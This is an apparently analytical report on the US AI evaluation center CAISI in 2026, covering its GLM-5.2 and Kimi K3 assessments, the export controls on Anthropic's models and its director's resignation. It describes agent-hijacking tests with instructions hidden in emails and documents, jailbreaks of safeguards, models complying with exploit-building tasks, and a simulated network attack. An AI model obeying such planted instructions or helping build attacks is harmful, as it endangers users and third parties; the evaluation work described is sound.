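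Their set-up was fairly close to the condition Z.ai had named. Each model had the same budget on a given test, for instance one million "weighted tokens" on PortBench. Every token a model wrote counted in full. New input counted at 23 percent, and all input, including text the model had already received, counted at another 2 percent. An agent would use up the budget exactly if it wrote 500,000 tokens, received a million new ones and processed 13.5 million tokens of input in total (500,000 + 230,000 + 270,000). The formula stops an agent from running out merely because it keeps rereading a long record of its own work.

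GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified, but about five times GLM-5.2's on PortBench. Training on public test problems may again explain some of the difference, since CAISI described PortBench, its private test, as "uncontaminated". GLM-5.2 may also be worse at rewriting a whole tool, as PortBench requires, than at repairing a single fault.

The staff took much the same precautions as they had with DeepSeek. This time they ran a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its customers. They reproduced two of the company's published results to check that compression had not reduced the model's performance.

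Since May, CAISI had added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, the visual puzzle test on which Brand and Lambert had criticized the center's scoring. It did not explain why it dropped ARC-AGI-2. The overall ranking again used item response theory and drew on 15 benchmarks. Without ARC-AGI-2, it no longer covered abstract reasoning, where V4 had trailed badly, so the change in tests may partly explain why the gap shrank from eight months in May to about six in July. A comparison with the nearest older model is also too rough to show that China was catching up by two months.

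### Agent hijacking

CAISI's staff also tested whether an attacker could take control of GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent. They used their simulated office, where the attacker had four possible goals and could hide instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents.

For each combination, they tried 31 attacks publicly available online, chose the one that worked best on practice cases, and measured its success on new ones. Choosing the best attack imitates an attacker who prepares carefully, and testing it on new cases keeps luck on the practice cases from inflating the result. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

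The staff then used their automated attacker to search for better attacks, with only one goal and one hiding place, and repeated the search five times. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the American closed ones. In its summary, CAISI cautiously describes the model as "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models. The result is encouraging for businesses that want to run it as an agent, but it comes from one invented office, and an attacker with more time or a different goal might do better.

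### Safeguards

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. CAISI's staff asked it for help with 30 cyber tasks, each with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the staff used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which would hinder an attacker who got past the refusal.

GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench. These tasks also involve building attacks, but they don't state a criminal purpose. The model seems to respond more to whether a request sounds malicious than to what the work could do. Refusing all such work would hinder security researchers, who build attacks to show that a flaw is real, but a criminal could easily leave out any mention of a malicious purpose.

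In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. The staff measured whether it answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were accurate. A confident, detailed but wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards, so the results do not show how much the model would help someone trying to cause harm.

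The comparison with American models is also slightly uneven, because CAISI tested them with their filters on and the Chinese models without any, since a person who downloads a model can run it that way. This is a fair way to assess the risk of someone misusing the downloaded model. It is less useful for judging Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not test and which may have filters.

The most important caveat is that users can modify any open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests, and no company can prevent this once the parameters are public. CAISI therefore described its results as a lower bound on how easily GLM-5.2 can be misused, because they cover only misuse through prompts.

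### Had the pause ended?

CAISI dated the assessment 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to the accompanying web page, CAISI (2026). Somebody was still editing it on 17 July, because a passage on Z.ai's finances gives the company's market value "as of July 17, 2026". During those nine days, the White House may have reviewed the assessment, NIST may have carried out its ordinary checks, or both.

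CAISI seems to have published no evaluations between the DeepSeek report of 1 May and the GLM-5.2 report, and NIST's running list of the center's news shows none. The eleven-week gap is weak evidence that the center withheld reports, because more than five of those weeks came before the Journal's story and the center had never published evaluations at a steady rate. The GLM-5.2 assessment is the only one known to have been finished during the pause, and CAISI published it nine days later. It is not known whether officials held back any others.

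The report's contents are harder to reconcile with the pause than its release is. The Journal had linked the instruction to fears about Mythos, yet a table in the government's report included Mythos Preview's score for building attacks on Chrome's software, along with new cyber results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If officials had thought that publishing such numbers was dangerous, they had either changed their minds or decided that the comparison with China was worth the risk.

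The pause may already have ended. On 23 July CAISI and the British institute published their assessment of Kimi K3, and CAISI later published one of GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai. These reports came out faster than those before the pause. But nobody announced that the pause was over, and 17 July was two weeks before the agencies' deadline for the new testing process.

The pause may instead have covered only reports on American models, or officials may have made an exception for Chinese ones. All three evaluations that followed were of Chinese models, with American ones included only for comparison. This explanation also fits the politics, since Budd had praised reports on Chinese models, and they showed the United States in the lead. They also did not strain relations with American companies, whose permission CAISI needed to examine their unreleased models.

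However, CAISI seems to have published no report devoted to an American model since Lutnick renamed it in 2025, though the list includes an earlier joint evaluation with the British. If the center was not publishing such reports anyway, their absence after July can't show that someone was still forbidding them. An exception for Chinese models is the most likely explanation, but the record would look much the same if the pause had simply lapsed.

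Members of Congress and reporters kept treating the instruction as if it were in force. In his letter of 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify blocking CAISI from publishing its assessments, yet quoted from the one on Kimi K3. In November an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that the center "has stopped publishing its research". This is wrong because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had been on NIST's website since July. The statement would be closer to the truth if limited to reports on American models.

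Khanna also complained, more specifically, that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer reported whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points or censored their answers. The AI Action Plan had told the center to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment has nothing on the subject. The DeepSeek evaluation in May had dealt with ability and cost, so the omission probably began before Cairncross and his colleagues gave their instruction.

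## June 2026: the export controls on Anthropic and CAISI's part in lifting them

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. CAISI's researchers tested Anthropic's safeguards during those weeks, and Fall held technical meetings in Washington, but more senior officials made the decisions.

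### The launch and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, the day the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public with a filter that passed requests for help with certain cybersecurity or biology tasks to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use its strongest models for cyber defense.

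According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), outside testers including the US government, the British AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic did not say which American agency took part. CAISI is the most likely, because it already had an agreement with the company for this kind of work.

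Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify flaws in software. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, so Jassy may have been responding to that request. White House officials then asked the NSA to check. It replied that users could remove Fable's safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

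Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor, partly because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The White House told Axios that it had also threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organization was a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing a threat.

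### The letter of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to discuss Fable. Cai and Haslett's sources, all in the administration, described a frantic 24-hour effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a remark from Politico's story that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

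People close to Anthropic remembered the day differently. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. A senior official said the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. All these people were unnamed and had reason to blame the other side. Their accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable and that it did not do so before the letter came.

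Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic the launch was the order's first test case. The complaint is weak because the order's testing framework was voluntary and did not yet exist. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei, at President Trump's direction, and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls, according to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Amodei realized that he would have to take the models offline and called back that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. If the official is right, Lutnick wanted a complete shutdown from the start, although his letter restricted only foreign access.

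### How an export control took a commercial model offline

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which usually apply to things like advanced chips and weapons parts. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license to export a particular item. He didn't have to publish a rule or consult the public first.

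The letter required Anthropic to get a license before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The rule on foreign persons relied on the "deemed export" principle, under which the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as shipping it to that person's home country. The restriction therefore covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees, though not permanent residents.

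Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, and the order took effect immediately. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that Lutnick had also warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans the order didn't cover.

Commerce's power to do this is doubtful. Lutnick cited a law that permits temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that there were public grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the firm knew of no precedent for using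 it against every foreigner.

The harder legal question is whether someone who prompts a model and gets an answer has received an export. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software on someone else's servers was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which implies that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to say Anthropic "releases" the technology to users, because they never see the model's parameters or source code.

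Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program isn't a deemed export under export law, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct much of the source code from it. Commerce had a stronger case about any foreign employees who handled the parameters directly.

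On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo.

### How serious was the weakness?

Officials believed that Amazon's discovery gave Fable users the stronger cyber abilities of Mythos. If so, Anthropic had given the public abilities it considered too dangerous for all but a few organizations.

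Anthropic maintained that the method had produced nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when staff gave the same problems to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that the staff tried could produce the same demonstration. Dozens of security researchers and technology workers made a similar argument in an open letter, saying the government had taken the best models away from defenders for no good reason.

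Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous. They are weaker evidence that the method was not dangerous, because someone who kept trying might have got more out of Fable than Amazon did. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down. The government ran its own tests but has not published them, so outsiders can't check whether it found anything worse.

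The two sides also had no common scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic later proposed one with four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. CAISI, whose duties include helping to write voluntary standards, would have been an obvious body to develop such a scale, but Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as its partners in drafting it.

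### The talks in Washington

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On Monday 15 June they met researchers from CAISI and officials from Cairncross's office in a working group at the Commerce Department. Anthropic's group included Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing models' dangerous abilities, and Nicholas Carlini, a senior security researcher. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in Evian, France. WIRED reported that the meetings ended that day with the controls still in place.

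Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, led the company's negotiations alongside Sarah Heck, its head of policy. One source told Axios that Brown could go through the model's behavior line by line with government specialists. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei's "hands-off role" in the Commerce talks reduced the friction. Axios' source disputed that anyone had replaced Amodei.

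Anthropic's engineers wanted to show that they had already solved the problem and were only refining the solution. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA told them that the changes weren't good enough, and the engineers made more changes. This is the most specific report of CAISI influencing the outcome, but it comes from one unnamed official who had an interest in showing that the government had been thorough.

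Anthropic trained a new classifier to filter requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic sets such filters to block borderline requests, so they also stop many harmless ones.

Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list had about 100 names, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026), while about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month. Fable stayed offline, and as of 29 June the Pentagon and the NSA had not agreed to its return.

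Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He wrote on X that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July.

### "Extraordinarily strong"

Anthropic wrote in its 30 June announcement that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The phrase has become the best-known description of CAISI's part in the affair. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted it in reporting Fall's departure.

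This description comes from Anthropic, which attributed the view to researchers at CAISI but did not quote a report or a named official. Anthropic didn't say how the researchers tested the safeguards, how many attacks they tried or whether any worked. CAISI has published no account of these tests, possibly because it was under instructions at the time not to publish its assessments.

Even so, the statement is probably accurate, though limited. Anthropic published it on the day Commerce lifted the controls, and misquoting the department's staff would have been a foolish risk.

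The statement is awkward for Commerce because it covers the old safeguards too. If CAISI's researchers thought Fable's launch protections were extraordinarily strong, the case for withdrawing it from everyone looks weak. The statement also seems to conflict with the report that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's early changes. The researchers may have thought the safeguards excellent overall and still wanted a better repair for the weakness Amazon had found. Or the NSA may have been more demanding than CAISI, and the official who spoke to Axios may not have distinguished between them.

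### Who decided what

Published accounts describe the main officials' parts in some detail, except for Fall's:

- Lutnick signed the letters that imposed and removed the controls. On 26 June he also determined that the safeguards for Mythos were adequate, and he reserved the right to change his mind, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
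- Bessent received Amazon's warning, joined the White House discussions and spoke to Amodei. He had no formal authority over export controls.
- Cairncross also took part in the discussions of 12 June and in calls with Anthropic, and later held technical meetings. He thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought that Cairncross lacked urgency.
- Fall was "holding technical meetings in D.C." while Lutnick negotiated at the G7, according to Axios.

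That remark is all that is publicly known about Fall's part. Axios did not say whom he met, what he proposed or whether he recommended lifting the controls. WIRED's report of the Monday talks mentions CAISI's researchers but not their director, and Axios' longer July account does not name him either. He may have led the government's side of the technical talks, since Axios reported that Lutnick's department did so. Or he may mainly have arranged the meetings and let his staff argue with Anthropic's engineers, which would have suited his background.

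### Was CAISI marginal?

CAISI probably played little part in the government's decision to impose the controls. Amazon found the weakness, and officials turned to the NSA to confirm it. No published account describes CAISI testing Amazon's method before Lutnick sent his letter. This fits the executive order, which had left CAISI out.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a House committee a somewhat different impression, saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that the analysis was done elsewhere in the department and cited CAISI, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

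Kessler's answer is the closest to an official account of CAISI's role, but it is vague. He said where in the department its experts work, but not that they had examined Fable's weakness before 12 June. Lutnick had also credited the bureau rather than CAISI. His notice of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to the bureau's own evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong foreign users. If Kessler was right that the bureau leaves such analysis to CAISI, its evaluation probably relied on tests by CAISI and perhaps the NSA.

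CAISI was much more important in the talks that followed. Its researchers were in the working group from the first Monday, tested the safeguards, and reportedly raised objections that led Anthropic's engineers to do more work. These reports come from WIRED, the company and a US official, who had different reasons to talk. Transformer described CAISI as sidelined, which is fair for policy and publication but not for this technical work.

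CAISI could measure how often the new classifier blocked Amazon's method, but Lutnick and the heads of several agencies decided whether 99 percent was enough and how much inconvenience to programmers the extra protection was worth. Those judgments also depended on how much officials trusted Anthropic and how badly businesses and allied governments wanted the models back. A bad result from CAISI could delay Fable's return, as the early objections seem to have done, but even after a good result the decision was still up to those officials.

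### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but the administration asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. The request came from Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

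OpenAI complied and released a preview to about 20 companies. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. OpenAI executives said they could not share details of how the White House approved the names. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, publicly called the limited launch "bad news". The administration agreed to a broad release about twelve days later, according to an 8 July Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

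CAISI has no documented role in this delay. It may well have tested GPT-5.6, because it had an agreement with OpenAI, and the company had given the government early access to the previous model (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) mentions an additional testing period after the preview began but doesn't identify the testers. OpenAI was still in daily technical discussions about the release when Fable returned.

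### A licensing system in practice

Lutnick did not formally breach the executive order's bar on mandatory licensing, because he acted under export law. But for two weeks no one outside Anthropic could use Mythos 5, and after that only organizations on a government list could. Lutnick could change that list "at any time". OpenAI's customers needed approval too, although no law required OpenAI to ask for it.

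Think tanks on both sides of American politics concluded that the government was now, in effect, licensing frontier models. On the day of OpenAI's preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The liberal Center for American Progress later made the same argument and warned that officials could use the power to favor their friends. It accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model.

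Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own limited launch as voluntary. That was formally true, and two cases are too few to make a system. But the government had published no standard for models to meet and no procedure for applying. This was arguably worse for developers than ordinary licensing, because they couldn't know in advance what would satisfy officials. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed Fable's return but criticized the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking."

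Kessler's testimony makes the word "voluntary" harder to defend. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still making a similar argument in October, saying that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

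## The resignation of 20 July and what followed

News that Fall was leaving CAISI came out on Monday 20 July 2026, three days after the center released its report on GLM-5.2. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation the same day but gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for less than three weeks, became the center's acting head. No permanent successor is publicly known to have taken over by early December.

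### How the news came out

Mitchell reported the resignation in the Daily Signal, citing two unnamed sources. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesperson, confirmed it to Axios, and both outlets presented the story as a scoop. Another spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, then told both outlets that "following Chris's departure" Raman would continue to oversee CAISI and would serve as acting director. As quoted by both outlets, her statement included no reason for the departure and no comment on Fall's work, whereas a Commerce official had thanked Burns in April.

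None of these reports quotes Fall. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the administration had not said why he resigned.

His last day in the job is also unclear. Eichamer spoke of the handover in the future tense, and MeriTalk wrote that Fall "is stepping down", so he may have stayed for a few days after 20 July.

### Raman as acting director

Raman came to NIST from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering. He took the oath of office on 30 June, and NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as its 18th director on 6 July. He was already Fall's superior, so his acting appointment removed a layer of management.

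This may have helped the center in one respect. Executive Order 14409 requires the agencies in charge of the new testing process to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. From July, the NIST director was also running CAISI, so Raman could speak for the center in those consultations without relying on a subordinate's account of its work.

However, he also had to run the rest of NIST, and CAISI was a tiny part of the agency. He had just arrived in government and presumably could not give the center much time. The center's own staff must have done most of the daily management, as they probably had before April.

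### Was the job always temporary?

The only official explanation came from an unnamed Commerce official, who told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary. The official added that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks".

Commerce's known statements from April do not support the first of these claims. Commerce announced Fall as "the next Director" and did not describe him as acting or interim, either in that announcement or in its statement to MeriTalk, but it called Raman "acting" as soon as he took over. No one is known to have called Fall's job temporary before the day his resignation became public.

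This silence is only weak evidence against the official's claim. Commerce had just removed Burns, and calling his replacement a stopgap would have drawn attention to the lack of a plan. The circumstances in April also fit a temporary appointment. The department needed someone at once, and Fall was already working there as an adviser. NIST had no permanent director either, so it would have been sensible to let the next one choose who would run CAISI.

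The dates also suggest that Fall did not walk out suddenly on 20 July. Raman had been in office for 20 days when the official spoke. If he had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, he must have started almost as soon as he arrived, or even before, so Commerce would have known by early July that it needed a new director.

But an early search doesn't show that the job was temporary from the start. Fall could have told his superiors in June that he wanted to leave, or they could have decided by then that they wanted someone else. The official's account of the search is also uncorroborated, and the official had an obvious interest in making the departure look orderly.

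The handover was also poor, given that the Commerce Department had supposedly expected it since April. The department had no successor ready after three months, and the news reached the public through unnamed sources. The promised announcement did not come in the next few weeks. NIST may simply have struggled to recruit, given the pay and the treatment of Burns.

Commerce probably regarded Fall as a short-term director by the end of June. It is much less certain that it saw him that way in April, or that it told him so.

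### The appearance of disorder

Reporters mostly treated the resignation as a sign of trouble. Axios called it "abrupt", and MeriTalk described it as the center's second change of leadership in three months. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the resignation left the agency without permanent leadership "at a delicate moment".

These accounts describe how the departure looked from outside and what it meant for the center. They report no dispute between Fall and his superiors, and no request that he resign. They are also compatible with the Commerce official's version, because the department could have planned a temporary appointment and still failed to arrange what came after it.

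CAISI had no power over developers, so the vacancy was less grave than Stanciuc's description of the center as the country's main AI oversight body suggests. The timing was still bad. MeriTalk reported that the administration was considering sanctions against Chinese AI companies it accused of distilling American models, which means training on their answers. NDTV, citing Axios, reported that officials were also exploring ways to restrict Chinese open models. David Sacks had argued over the weekend that any such regulation should address security risks, not protect American companies from competition.

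CAISI measured what those Chinese models could do and how easily people could misuse them. Its director, who had just resigned, would have been a natural person to explain to senior officials which of the risks were real.

### Had the administration sidelined the center?

Some coverage suggested a different background to the resignation, without calling it the cause. NDTV wrote that CAISI had recently been sidelined in some of the administration's biggest AI decisions. It cited Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity program that the White House launched on 14 July, six days before the news about Fall.

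Gold Eagle is the software-flaw clearinghouse that President Trump ordered on 2 June. AI had made it much easier to find flaws, so defenders risked receiving more reports than they could handle, many of them duplicates. According to the law firm Steptoe, the clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws, check that reported flaws are genuine, and decide which to repair first under the executive order. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the program had already begun taking in and ranking reports.

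NDTV reported that CAISI was "notably absent" and that the Commerce Department was among the named participants, but the second claim appears to be wrong. The White House announcement names the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). It quotes Bessent, Hegseth, Mullin and Cairncross, but not Lutnick. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the same three departments as carrying out the program.

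The officials Steptoe lists from the order include the heads of the NSA and CISA but nobody from Commerce. Since the whole department was missing, nobody had to decide to leave out CAISI specifically, and its omission was part of the broader defeat Commerce had suffered in June. By 14 July CAISI had been left out for six weeks, so its absence that day can't have surprised Fall.

CAISI was also not an obvious member of Gold Eagle, because its staff test AI models, while the program deals with flaws in ordinary software, whether people or AI find them. NIST as a whole had a better claim because it maintains the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of known software flaws. Knowing what flaws the newest models could find would have helped the program, but CAISI could supply that information without formally joining.

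NDTV separately described a debate in Washington over rules for future AI models. In July, after Anthropic restored access to Fable, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry lead an independent body to supervise the most advanced systems. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine them. Brokerages that deal with the public generally must belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

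NDTV pointed out that setting technical standards and evaluating models was already CAISI's job. A body funded by the companies could hire experts CAISI could not afford, and compulsory membership would give it powers CAISI lacked, but it might also treat those companies leniently. CAISI could have lost its work to such a body or become the public agency that supervised it.

Hassabis's company had signed a testing agreement with CAISI two months earlier, so his proposal suggests that one of the center's partners thought the existing arrangement was not enough. The proposal is not evidence that the administration was pushing CAISI aside, because Hassabis did not work for the administration.

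Better evidence for that view comes from June, when the executive order did not mention CAISI and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. Other evidence weakens it. CAISI's researchers took part in the talks over Anthropic's models, and the center released its longest known report of the year three days before the resignation became public. Commerce's standing in the White House was not simply falling, either. In June Axios reported that Lutnick, once said to be out of favor, was "back in the game" because of the export controls, and a senior official praised him for fixing a problem. But most of that credit went to Lutnick personally, and it gave CAISI no new authority.

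The center had lost influence over policy while keeping much of its technical work. The July reports contain no complaint from Fall about this and no colleague's account of how he felt, but it is reasonable to suspect that he was frustrated, as many directors would have been. If he did resign in frustration, the instruction to stop publishing is a more plausible cause than Gold Eagle, because it restricted what his own staff could do. However, he left just after the center had published again, which weakens even that explanation.

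He may also have had personal reasons, or may have agreed to stay only a short time. The public evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The center's first publication after the news of Fall's resignation was a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, released on 23 July. It assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

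The two institutes probably began testing Kimi K3 while Fall was still director. Moonshot released the model on Thursday 16 July, his resignation became public on Monday 20 July, and the institutes published their results on Thursday 23 July. They did not say when testing began, but it would have been hard to run and write up the tests in the three days after the resignation became public. Fall may still have been in office when the results came out, depending on his last day. There is no record of what he contributed to the work.

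The institutes tested whether Kimi K3 could build attacks on the software in the Chrome browser. They also ran it through "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the British institute had used on Mythos Preview in April. The network has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to exploit a chain of weaknesses to complete the attack. In July each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

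UK AISI and CAISI reported the following averages, along with how often the models finished the whole attack:

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10, for the two most reliable |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

Kimi K3 was thus well behind the best American models but well ahead of the best Chinese model from a month earlier. In April, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, had reached step 16 on average. If the conditions were similar, Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, which was five months older.

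In its report of 17 July, CAISI had judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, but on the simulated network GLM-5.2 got only to step 11. CAISI's judgment was based on a wider range of tasks, and the British may have run Opus 4.6 under different limits. Still, a long attack seems to have been harder for GLM-5.2 than its overall cyber rating would suggest.

One success in ten attempts leaves the true success rate very uncertain, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval running from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. But even a model that succeeded one time in ten would be useful to an attacker who could keep trying, since seven attempts would give about a 52 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷).

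The simulated network was an easy target because setting off alarms carried no penalty and its designers had built in a path to the end. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting this kind of work.

They called the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. The speed was still useful, because Moonshot planned to make the model's parameters public by 27 July and companies had a few days' warning before anyone could download it.

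### GLM-5.3 and the new guidance

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, nearly four weeks after the news of Fall's departure. CAISI published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities on 17 September, the center's first known evaluation conducted entirely after he left.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, tested in more detail how people could misuse the model. They found that it could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in the spring. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the test, but failed against Claude models with safeguards in place.

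Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to present an open Chinese rival as dangerous. A government assessment is valuable here because the agency had no product to sell. CAISI's finding supports Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities, but Anthropic's figures for the safeguards still rest on its own tests.

If both findings are right, abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April became available in a downloadable model within about five months. Anthropic's researchers also pointed out that defenders could use the model to secure their own systems.

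The center also continued to write guidance. NIST lists two documents from the autumn under the center's newest name. One sets out practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of AI models. The AI Action Plan had already given the center a role in this area.

The other is a draft on how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model. Benchmarks measure what a model can do alone. To measure uplift, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model, for example by giving one group the model and another only a search engine. The distinction matters especially for biological weapons, where a model may answer exam questions correctly but give a beginner little practical help. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

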